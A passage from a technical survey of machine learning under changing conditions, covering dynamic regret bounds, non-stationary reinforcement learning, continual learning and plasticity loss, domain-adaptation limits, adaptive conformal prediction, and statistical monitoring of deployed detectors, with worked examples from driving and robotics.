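In the example, this is 1,000, or 0.1 per step, up to constants. The constants matter, since the same schedule gives 0.30 in the table.

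Gradient descent with a fixed step size achieves the same rate without restarts. The step has to be $(V/T)^{1/3}$ times r/G, where r is the radius of the set of allowed actions and G is an upper bound on the losses and their slopes. In the example, the step is a tenth of r/G. The common schedule that shrinks the step as 1/√t would reduce it to a hundredth of r/G by the end, which may be too small to follow a late change.

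The result requires a loss that is convex in the numbers the learner adjusts. The best action must always lie inside the allowed set, with some room around it. After each step, the learner must also receive an estimate of the slope that is right on average, with limited noise. Retraining the last layer of a network could meet these conditions if correct labels arrive promptly. A pedestrian detector in service rarely gets such labels, but a robot arm that predicts its own movements gets the right answer a moment later. The guarantee holds on average over the noise, even for the worst sequence within the budget. It applies to the whole run, including the steps just after a change, but not to any particular version of the model.

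Besbes and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm can improve only the constant. In their proof, the loss function is drawn at random from two nearly flat ones at the start of each batch of steps. The two are so similar that a learner cannot reliably tell them apart using the noisy slopes from one batch, but different enough that a wrong guess noticeably increases the loss. Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, allow the better rate of √(VT), which would be 0.03 per step in the example.

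Dividing the general rate by T gives an average excess loss of about $(V/T)^{1/3}$, which depends only on V/T, the average change per step. A change of 0.001 per step gives an average excess loss of about 0.1, and lowering that to 0.01 requires a change of 0.000001 per step. If conditions keep drifting at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, so running longer doesn't reduce this average. With V = T, the bound gives no useful guarantee because it allows an excess loss of order 1 at every step.

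Engineers also have to know V to choose the schedule. If they assume V = 1 when it is really 10, they restart every 464 steps instead of every 100, and the order of the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.46 per step.

### Learners that act

In reinforcement learning, a robot sees only the results of the actions it took. Its dynamic regret is how much less reward it earned than the best policy for each episode would have. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures variation by adding up the changes in rewards and in the probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) instead assumes a limit on the total change in the function that describes how the machine moves. This assumption suits a machine with a joint that wears down.

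Wei and Luo (2021) reported in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that a learner can reach the best possible rate in many settings without knowing V. Their method, MASTER, schedules copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over short and long periods. It always follows the copy with the shortest period, and restarts when rewards differ too much from what a stable world would produce. The stated bound is the smaller of √(LT) and $V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$, where L is one more than the number of changes. With three changes in 10,000 steps, √(LT) is 200, or 0.02 per step. For robots that run without separate episodes, the full result required knowing either L and V or how long it can take to get from one state to another.

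Later work casts doubt on this bound. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's tests for change cannot trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or almost four years at ten decisions a second. They also showed that the regret bound is larger than the worst possible regret for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, or more than a million years at that speed. Then *DARLING* (2026) reported an error in the regret proof and said an easy fix was unlikely. The rate may still be achievable, but the published proof does not establish it. For a problem without states, *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) reached $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ without knowing V, but it builds on Wei and Luo's scheduling framework, so the error may affect it too.

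Alternatively, a second learner can choose the settings. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) divides the run into windows, tries one of about ln T settings in each (ten settings for 10,000 steps), and favours those that have earned more reward. This gives a bound without a known V, but the learner earns less reward while it tries poor settings. In Wei and Luo's comparison, this kind of selection added regret of order $T^{3/4}$, or another 0.1 per step in the running example.

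Another option is to detect changes explicitly. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary learner with a statistical test that compares average rewards before and after each possible moment of change. The learner must also try a small set of actions at regular intervals. Without these forced trials, a delivery robot that always takes its favourite corridor would never notice that a shorter one had reopened. If the ordinary learner has regret of order √n over n steps in a stable world, the combination has regret of order √((N+1)T) over T steps with N changes, provided that the forced trials do not add too much regret. The method does not require knowing N.

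That guarantee holds only if every change noticeably shifts some monitored average and the changes are far enough apart for each to be detected. It also covers only bandit problems, in which an action does not affect later situations. In experiments without the spacing requirement, the method still outperformed its competitors in nine kinds of bandit problem. When conditions drifted continuously, it did best at slow drift, but at faster drift a method that gradually discounts old data did better in two of three tests.

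Changes are harder to detect when they have no clear start. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023) ran an existing change detector on a smoothly varying signal. When they made it slightly more sensitive, it reported 34 changes, none at a sensible boundary.

For controllers that plan ahead with a learned model of the robot's motion, *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds expected dynamic regret over T steps by order $T^{3/4}$ plus a term for model error. If the model cannot represent the motion exactly and is off by a constant amount at each step, this term grows in proportion to T. The average regret per step allowed by the bound is then proportional to the model error, however much data the robot collects.

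None of these bounds rules out rare disasters, because each limits only a total, usually an expected total. An expected dynamic regret of 1,000 over 10,000 steps is compatible with 1,000 collisions with a loss of 1 each, or with a 10% chance that the robot fails at all 10,000 steps. Assigning a higher loss to collisions does not solve this, because the constant in the bound grows with the largest possible loss, so limiting physical danger requires separate methods.

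### Should a learner try to keep everything?

Low regret does not require a learner to remember anything it no longer uses. Researchers disagree about whether that is a problem. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that trying to retain everything learned can slow adaptation. They compare a joint learner, which trains on the data from all tasks so far, with a learner that resets its weights at each new task and trains on that task alone. Both get the same number of updates and the same batch size. Each is scored by its average error on the current task over the whole sequence of tasks, and neither is tested on old tasks at the end.

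The joint learner's advantage on a task is its head start minus the price of compromise. The head start is the extra error that the reset learner makes, on average, while it catches up. The price of compromise is how much worse the joint learner remains once both have finished learning, because its weights have to serve old tasks as well. As tasks get longer, the head start counts for less, but the compromise costs the same at every step. The two learners break even at a critical task duration,

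$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\text{total error saved by the head start}}{\text{price of compromise per step}}.$$

If the head start saves 240 units of error and the compromise adds 0.04 units per step, joint training reduces total error only for tasks shorter than 6,000 steps. If the compromise adds no error, this argument provides no reason to forget.

| Benchmark | Joint learner | Reset learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
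| Ten image classes as they changed from 2004 to 2014 | 0.681 accuracy | 0.465 accuracy |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 0.430 accuracy | 0.470 accuracy |
| Ten simulated robot-arm tasks | 0.274 success rate | 0.514 success rate |

On the slowly changing images, quadrupling the task length cut the joint learner's advantage from 0.216 to 0.10. The robot result matters most here, but it comes from one task order, and success rates varied widely around both averages.

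Lanzillotta and colleagues also analyse a simple model with quadratic losses. If the best weights move steadily in one direction, as they might for an ageing sensor, the extra loss from compromising between tasks grows with the square of the number of tasks. If the best weights stay within a fixed region, the extra loss stays bounded. Under controlled drift, a learner trained on a window of recent tasks did better than learners trained on only the latest task or on all tasks so far.

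The case for retaining what was learned is that old conditions often return. Hamadanian and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a 3 × 3 grid, where a trap in the central square is sometimes active and the robot can see when it is. The robot loses 3 points on the short route through the centre and 5 on the detour. An ordinary learner mastered the short route, then trained with the trap active for 12,000 rounds. When the trap was turned off, the learner needed about 2,000 rounds to recover. Their own method recovered almost at once. It improves the policy on fresh experience but limits how much the policy's outputs may change on stored experience from clearly different conditions.

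Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner can, in principle, adapt without forgetting if it uses exact Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of every possible explanation as data arrive. Real learners have limited memory and computing time, so engineers have to decide which conditions are worth using them on.

Average error is a poor guide to that decision when a condition is rare and dangerous. If a city has one day of black ice a year, a detector that fails completely that day raises its average error for the year by only 0.003. Lanzillotta and colleagues accept that full retention is still the right standard when memory matters for more than current performance.

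### Past losses as queues

Instead of choosing one goal, engineers can set a tolerance for forgetting and let the training procedure enforce it over time. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, do this with a method called COLD, which borrows from the control of communication networks. There, a controller keeps queues of waiting data from growing without limit while it minimises some cost. COLD keeps a virtual queue for each old task k. After each new task t, it updates the queue by

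$$Q_k[t] = \max\left\{Q_k[t-1] + \hat\Phi_k(w_t) - \hat\Phi_k(w_{t-1}) - \delta,\; 0\right\}.$$

Here $\hat\Phi_k(w)$ is the loss on the stored examples from task k with weights w, and δ is the tolerance. Suppose δ is 0.02. If an update raises the loss for city A by 0.05, the queue grows to 0.03. If the next update raises the loss by 0.04, the queue grows to 0.05. An update that then lowers the loss by 0.03 empties the queue.

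When the model learns a new task, COLD minimises the new task's loss times a weight c, plus each old task's loss times the length of its queue. (Shah and colleagues call this weight V, but it is unrelated to the variation budget.) The old tasks that have degraded most therefore get the most protection. If the model solves each minimisation exactly, its average loss on new tasks exceeds that of an ideal learner by at most order 1/c, where the ideal learner keeps the loss on every old task close to that task's best. The average queue length is at most of order c, so doubling c halves the limit on excess loss but roughly doubles the limit on queue length. The limit on queue length also rises when successive tasks differ more or the stored examples represent them poorly. For ordinary gradient descent, the theory bounds the average size of the gradient on the new task, which is a weaker result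 because a small gradient does not imply a small loss.

Keeping the queue stable limits how fast the model forgets, but not how much it forgets in the end. COLD compares each model only with the previous one, so an update that raises the loss for city A by exactly 0.02 leaves an empty queue empty. Fifty such updates would raise the loss by 1.0, and the queue would still be empty. A variant called COLD-Oracle avoids this by comparing each model with the best earlier one for each task, but it has to store the earlier models. In experiments on standard benchmarks, the approach was more accurate than a wide range of other methods and competitive on forgetting.

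### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains on many tasks can also lose its plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning anything new. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image-classification tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse until they learned no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used neurons to random weights prevented the decline.

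A network with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its output is v·max(0, u), and its loss is half the squared error. It starts with u = 0.5 and v = 1, so the output is 0.5. The target output in the first task is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes u to −0.25 and v to 0.625. The output is now 0, and it stays at 0 under any small change to the weights, so both gradients are zero. If the target in the next task is 1, the weights never change and the loss stays at 0.5, even though u = v = 1 would solve the task perfectly.

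Dynamic regret grows without limit even though the world changed only once. Regret theory for convex problems does not cover this failure because a convex loss has no such traps. Following the slope downhill leads towards the best action from any starting point. The theorem of Besbes and colleagues therefore holds wherever the learner starts after a restart, so in a convex problem, weights left over from earlier tasks cannot ruin later learning. In a neural network, the starting point can determine whether it learns at all.

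Dead neurons explain only part of the loss of plasticity. *Spectral collapse drives loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2026 conference paper, traces it to the curvature of the loss function. Before a network fails to learn a new task, most directions in weight space have become almost flat, so gradient descent makes little progress. Other work from 2026 reports that the choice of activation function can sustain plasticity and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improves it in language models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes forgetting and plasticity loss together, in terms of how each update affects later ones.

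Most of this evidence comes from abrupt changes between artificial tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) examines slower change, like the kind a car would meet as its camera ages. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether larger models avoid plasticity loss. Engineers who retrain offline can avoid it by starting each release from fresh weights or an early checkpoint, if they have kept the old data. A robot that learns on board for years would have to reset part of its network instead, which may erase skills it still needs.

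## What can be promised about errors when conditions have shifted?

No method can guarantee a low error rate in new conditions without either correct answers from those conditions or an assumption about how they relate to the old ones. When correct answers arrive, even late, a simple method keeps the long-run miss rate close to a chosen target on any data stream. But this guarantee covers only the average, so a car can meet it and still miss every pedestrian in fog.

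### New data without labels

Suppose engineers trained a pedestrian detector in a sunny city, and the car now sends back unlabelled frames from a snowy one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error rate in the new city for any detector h from a given class of models:

$$\varepsilon_{new}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{old}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda.$$

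Here ε is an error rate and d is a distance between the two sets of images. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the old city's images and some fraction of the new city's, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof compares h with the best shared model. Suppose h is wrong on 2% of the old frames, and the shared model is wrong on 1% of the old frames and 2% of the new ones. The two models can disagree on at most 3% of the old frames, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. If d/2 is 10 points, their disagreement can rise by at most 10 points, to 13% of the new frames. The shared model is wrong on 2% of the new frames, so h is wrong on at most 15% of them. This is the sum of h's error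 on the old frames (2%), d/2 (10%) and the shared model's errors on the old and new frames (1% + 2%).

Engineers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to distinguish old frames from new ones. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that is right 53.4% of the time, as in the earlier comparison of road-testing weeks, puts d/2 at 6.8 points, if no classifier of the relevant kind does better. Snow is much easier to recognise, and if the classifier is almost always right, d/2 is close to 100 points and the bound is useless.

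The estimate also needs a correction for the limited number of frames. With 100,000 frames from each city and 95% confidence, the correction is 20 percentage points for a model class with a VC dimension of 10 and 198 for one with a VC dimension of 1,000. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound can show what matters but can't supply a figure for a real detector.

The λ term is harder to deal with because it includes an error rate on the new data, which nobody can calculate without labels. Engineers who had enough labels to estimate λ could measure the detector's own error instead. A small λ is a reasonable assumption for finding pedestrians, but not for choosing a lane after a move from France to Britain.

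Some methods try to reduce d by training the network until its internal features look the same in both cities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this alignment cannot make the new error small if the best shared classifier is bad. Alignment can even make λ larger. For example, a network that matched snowy pedestrians with sunny lamp posts could bring d close to zero while making λ large, and nobody could detect the mistake from the unlabelled frames.

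### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A better algorithm can't remove the need to assume that both d and λ are small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with a simple construction. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The old data occupy only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the new data occupy only the even-numbered points. With enough points, models that split the line at a threshold can barely separate the two sets, so d is tiny.

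The labels at the even points could all be 0 or all be 1. Both possibilities fit everything the learner has seen. Because no input appears in both sets, they also fit covariate shift, in which the link between input and answer stays the same. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

The theorem covers every learning algorithm, given any number of labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. However small d is required to be, there are old and new distributions for which any such algorithm has, under some labelling that respects covariate shift, at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. A companion theorem gives the same result when λ is small but d is not. Assuming that both are small is enough for a guarantee, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

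Real images aren't points on a line with alternating gaps, and a detector that handles a pedestrian in one frame will probably handle a nearly identical pedestrian in the next. But relying on such similarity means assuming something about how old and new data are related, and that assumption is weakest for the changes that worry engineers most. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, a learner can need more and more examples as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new conditions, so collecting such frames can provably help.

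Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones can also make a model much worse. In another construction by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, inputs range from 0 to 1, and the old labels are 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where they are 0. The models must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold on the old data is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only for inputs above 0.9.

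Suppose all the new inputs lie in that last tenth. A learner that reweights the old data to match them uses only inputs above 0.9, so it learns to answer 1. If the labels have stayed the same, it makes no errors, while ordinary training is wrong every time. If the labels in that tenth have changed to 0, reweighting is wrong every time and ordinary training makes no errors. The learner's data are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to decide whether to reweight.

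### Training for every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for many possible shifts before any of them happens. Engineers choose a distance ρ and train the model to do well on the worst distribution within that distance of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, W(Q,\hat P)\,\le\, \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{loss}(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the training data, θ is the weights, and W is usually the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the new conditions lie within ρ of $\hat P$, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the model's average loss there. The limit applies before the car meets those conditions and requires no labels from them.

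Finding the worst distribution exactly is usually too hard for a neural network. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) replace the hard limit with a penalty, scaled by γ, for moving an example. During training, each example moves in the direction that increases the loss until moving it further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. The model then trains on these altered examples. If the loss rises by 2 per unit of movement and the penalty is 10 times the squared distance, the example moves by 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.2 and adds a penalty of 0.1.

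For smooth losses, Sinha and colleagues prove that this method achieves moderate robustness with little extra computation or data, and they can certify the result for the whole population, not only the training set. Their method matched or outperformed heuristic defences on perturbations too small to see, but fog and snow change images visibly, so moderate robustness may not cover them.

When the loss is a straight-line function of the uncertain quantity, the effect of allowing a larger distance (the radius) can be calculated exactly. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses the formula for this case, where the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus the radius times the sensitivity of the loss to that quantity. With an average loss of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 2, a radius of 0.01 gives a worst case of 0.07, and a radius of 0.1 gives 0.25.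 Training therefore favours decisions with low sensitivity, even if they do worse under ordinary conditions.

In *Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid* (2025), a small energy network earned about $593 on fresh data with the least cautious plan and lost about $440 with the most cautious. The plan stopped making money at a radius of around 5.4. Similarly, a car that was too cautious would brake for shadows.

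The choice is harder for images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance between two images is the average change per pixel, and fog brightens every pixel by 0.2. A ball that includes the foggy images then needs a radius of at least 0.2. But no two images are more than 1 apart, so the same ball also includes data in which one frame in five has been replaced by any other image but keeps its label. For example, a fifth of the frames could be empty streets labelled "pedestrian". Any detector that answers "pedestrian" for some images and "no pedestrian" for others therefore has a worst-case error rate of at least 20% in this ball, however well it handles fog.

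Engineers can choose the radius in several ways, but none removes the difficulty. They can test candidate values on held-out data or use statistical theory to find a radius that contains the true distribution with high probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains one model to predict the ball's centre and another to predict its radius. Its certificate still depends on the ball containing the true distribution at the required rate. Past shifts can help calibrate that rate, but they give no assurance about a kind of weather the fleet has never encountered.

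### When the right answer arrives late

A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds can check its prediction two seconds later. Conformal prediction uses these checks to size the region around each predicted position so that it contains the true position at a chosen rate.

In the standard version, engineers collect prediction errors on a calibration set not used for training. With 999 such errors and a target of 90%, they sort the errors and take the 900th smallest, say 0.6 metres. They then draw a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around every later prediction. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the thousand cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand. The true position therefore falls within the circle with a probability of 900/1,000. This holds even if the prediction model is bad,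 but the circles will then be large. When conditions shift, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting the nominal miss rate after every prediction. If α is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate the method currently aims for, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

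where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and makes the next circle larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005 and makes the next circle slightly smaller. One miss and nine hits cancel out, which is exactly the target rate.

The proof takes two steps. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method outputs a set that contains every possible position. The next prediction can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ goes back up. If $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, the set is empty and the next prediction must miss, so $\alpha_t$ comes back down. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the total change in $\alpha_t$ equals γ times the gap between the expected and actual numbers of misses. Since the level can't move far, that gap can't be large either:

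$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

With a starting value of $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the average miss rate after 10,000 predictions can differ from the 10% target by at most 0.905/50 = 0.0181, so it must lie between about 8.2% and 11.8%. This holds with certainty for every sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses, and even if the prediction model changes along the way. It is one of the few guarantees for changing conditions that require no assumption about the change, but it covers only the average over the run so far.

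Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of twelve stocks. They show results for four, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from random variation around 90%, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

The formula assumes that each answer arrives before the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse answers that arrive τ steps late. Their version splits into τ interleaved sequences, each of which updates only once every τ steps, and the limit becomes τ times as large. At ten predictions a second, a two-second forecast has a delay of 20 steps:

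| Number of predictions | Limit with immediate answers | Limit with a 20-step delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18.1 points | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 36.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 0.4 points |

A delay also matters more when conditions change quickly. El Halabi and Brandt measure the delay relative to how long past errors help predict future ones. In simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors were correlated over time, but less well when they changed mainly in size or switched between regimes.

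### A good average and a bad minute

A method can have an overall miss rate of 10% and still miss every frame in fog. Suppose a car with immediate feedback meets ten frames of fog in every 200, its calibration errors all come from clear weather, and errors in fog are far larger. The method can miss all ten foggy frames each time and compensate by missing only about 5% of the clear frames, so that its overall miss rate is exactly 10%. The level moves between about 0.03 and 0.075, so the sets never become large enough to cover the errors in fog.

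In a longer stretch of fog, the method does react, but starting from a level of 0.1, it needs 23 consecutive misses before the set contains everything. At ten frames a second, that takes 2.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 32 metres. With the 20-step delay, each of the 20 interleaved sequences needs its own 23 misses, so the car could miss 460 predictions in a row, over 46 seconds.

With the step size raised to 0.05, the method reacts after three misses, and the limit after 10,000 predictions falls to 0.2 points. But the sets then swing between very large and very small, because three unlucky misses are enough to make the next set infinite.

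Meeting the target doesn't require knowledge of pedestrians either. A method that outputs the whole street nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has a miss rate of exactly 10%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same criticism, that a correct long-run rate doesn't ensure that coverage is reliable at any individual time or that the sets are informative.

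The proof also relies on infinite sets. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the method to robots that plan with a learned world model, states explicitly that engineers must not clip $\alpha_t$ and that the threshold must become infinite when the level reaches zero. If a planner caps every radius at five metres because larger ones leave the robot nowhere to go, the guarantee no longer holds.

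### Better sets, and robots that use them

A 2022 follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, adapts to shifts of unknown size and bounds coverage over shorter periods. The 2021 paper also had such a bound, but it assumed that the size of the shift was known, that the data followed a particular statistical model and that nobody refitted the predictor. A machine that keeps learning violates the last assumption by definition. The 2022 result drops all three assumptions, but it needs the miss rate to change smoothly with the level. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) removes the need to choose a step size and achieves the best known guarantee for a finite number of predictions.

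Engineers might prefer a stricter promise, that the number of misses never exceeds a budget. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, worked out the minimum extra set size this requires, added up over T predictions. The expected total at a time fixed in advance is of order log T. The largest expected total over all fixed times is of order $T^{1/3}$, and the expected total at the worst moment, chosen with hindsight, is of order √T. For 10,000 predictions, these are about 9, 22 and 100, up to constants. Even 100 is small when spread over all the predictions. But Liu proves that the extra size is needed even when conditions never change and the method already knows the ideal set, so a car in shifting weather will probably need more.

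If prediction sets grow too large, a robot may be unable to plan a path. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for robots that move through crowds. The planner predicts each pedestrian's path 12 steps ahead and keeps the robot out of the region where the pedestrian might be. When pedestrians behaved differently from those in the training data, adaptive conformal prediction repeatedly produced infinite sets, and the planner could not find a path.

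Guo and colleagues replaced it with a method that adjusts the radius directly. With a target of 10% and a step of 5 centimetres, for example, a miss would add 4.5 centimetres and a hit would subtract 0.5. Their full method, conformal proportional–integral control, adds a correction for the accumulated number of misses. These are the results in a simulated crowd of eight people who walked in random directions:

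| How the robot set its margins | Reached the goal | Runs with a collision | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Direct adjustment of the radius | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
| With the correction for accumulated misses | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

The robots that reached their goals also had more collisions. But if this test used ten runs per method, as the main comparison did, a difference of ten percentage points is a single run. In the main comparison, across three kinds of crowd and up to 12 pedestrians, the complete system reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. The team also ran the system on a four-legged robot.

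The guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Over a long run, the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most the target rate, plus a correction, plus the share of steps on which it lost track of a pedestrian or could not certify any action as safe. That last share could be large in a dense crowd. The correction shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of steps. With the method's saturation constant set to 0.1, it would be about 1.7 percentage points after 10,000 steps and still 1.1 after a million.

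For driving, *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates on whole drives instead of individual moments, which avoids treating thousands of similar frames as independent evidence. It takes the worst error in the predicted safety clearance from each calibration drive, then adds enough margin to cover the clearance throughout a new drive at the chosen rate. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 calibration drives, and the new drive has to be exchangeable with them, so the guarantee doesn't cover a first drive in snow.

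### Raising an alarm at the right time

If engineers can't promise that errors will stay low, they can at least try to detect when errors have risen. But repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms likely. If engineers compare the current error rate with the old one every week, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years is 99.5%, assuming the tests are independent. Each false alarm may take a working fleet off the road.

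Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, build on a test by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas for models whose correct answers arrive after each prediction. The test computes an upper confidence limit U on the model's original error rate. After each new batch of data, it also computes a lower confidence limit $L_t$ on the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when

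$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{tol},$$

where $\varepsilon_{tol}$ is the increase that engineers are willing to accept. The lower limits come from a confidence sequence, which is wide enough to be correct at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. If the lower limits fail with a probability of at most 17.5% and the upper limit with at most 2.5%, the values in the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%. This holds for any kind of shift, as long as losses are bounded and examples are independent. Successive video frames aren't independent, so a car would need to sample them sparsely.

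The tolerance prevents alarms over harmless shifts. A monitor that checks only the images will react to the first snowfall even if the detector works well in snow. In one experiment, error rates on satellite images rose steadily from year to year but stayed within a tolerance of five points, and the alarm correctly did not go off.

Controlling false alarms delays detection. Suppose a detector has been wrong on 5% of 10,000 frames, and its error rate then jumps to 25%. With a tolerance of five points, an alarm is justified only once the average error rate since release exceeds 10%, which takes another 3,333 frames even with no statistical uncertainty. If the jump came after a million frames, it would take 333,333. Restarting the average at regular intervals would shorten the delay, but each restart is another opportunity for a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay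 may be too long where late detection is much more harmful than a false alarm, as it surely is where pedestrians are involved. They suggest limiting how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever occurs.

### Adapting without labels

TENT, a well-known method of test-time adaptation, changes a model's weights during use to make its predictions on unlabelled data more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.50 for a prediction of 80% "pedestrian" and 20% "no pedestrian", and 0.06 when the split is 99% to 1%. This often helps when the model's predictions are still mostly right but have become less certain, as after a moderate change in image quality.

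A model can become certain without being right. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" with 100% confidence for every frame has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, whatever is on the road, and nothing in the objective penalises this. Schirmer and colleagues caused such a collapse by running TENT with a high learning rate on images with only the mildest level of added noise. After a few steps, the model assigned every image to the same class. Failures like this often go unnoticed because there are no labels during adaptation.

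Their monitor estimates the damage without labels from the new data. It classes a prediction as uncertain if the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Every uncertain prediction is either wrong or right. If uncertain but correct predictions are no more common than they were on the old data, then

$$\text{new error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share uncertain now} - \text{share uncertain but correct before}.$$

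If 30% of the new frames are uncertain and 6% of the old frames were uncertain but correct, the new error rate is at least 24%. The sequential test uses this lower limit in place of the measured errors. The limit holds even if uncertain but correct predictions become more common, as long as, on average over time, the increase does not exceed the share of predictions that are confident but wrong.

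Adaptation changes how confident the model is, so a fixed threshold would soon become misleading. The monitor therefore chooses a new threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled examples from the old conditions. This also lets it detect a collapse. In the experiment with the high learning rate, the alarm followed soon after the error rate rose.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. Under the most severe image noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four. It also detected a real decline on school portraits from later decades and raised no alarm on unchanged data. With methods that adapt only the last layer, it failed to raise an alarm under severe shifts until the researchers replaced model confidence with the distance to the nearest class's typical features. All of these tests used image classification, and none used driving data.

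Like λ, the assumption behind the monitor can't be checked without labels. The monitor may raise a false alarm if fog lowers a detector's confidence but leaves its outputs correct. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor raises no alarm if fog makes the detector miss pedestrians with high confidence, because the share of uncertain frames doesn't rise. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is still safe.

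Cars have one advantage over the image classifiers in these experiments, because a detector that misses a pedestrian at 60 metres often finds them at 15, and the later frame can then be used to label the earlier one. With enough of these late labels, engineers could run the labelled test instead. That test would still not count pedestrians whom the car never detects.

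## Can a robot be kept within physical limits while it learns?

Engineers can keep a robot within stated physical limits while it learns by letting a simple, trusted controller override the learned one. The guarantee holds at all times, even during an update, whatever the learned controller outputs. But it depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings, so it fails if the road is more slippery than the model allows or the sensors miss an obstacle.

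### A trusted controller in reserve

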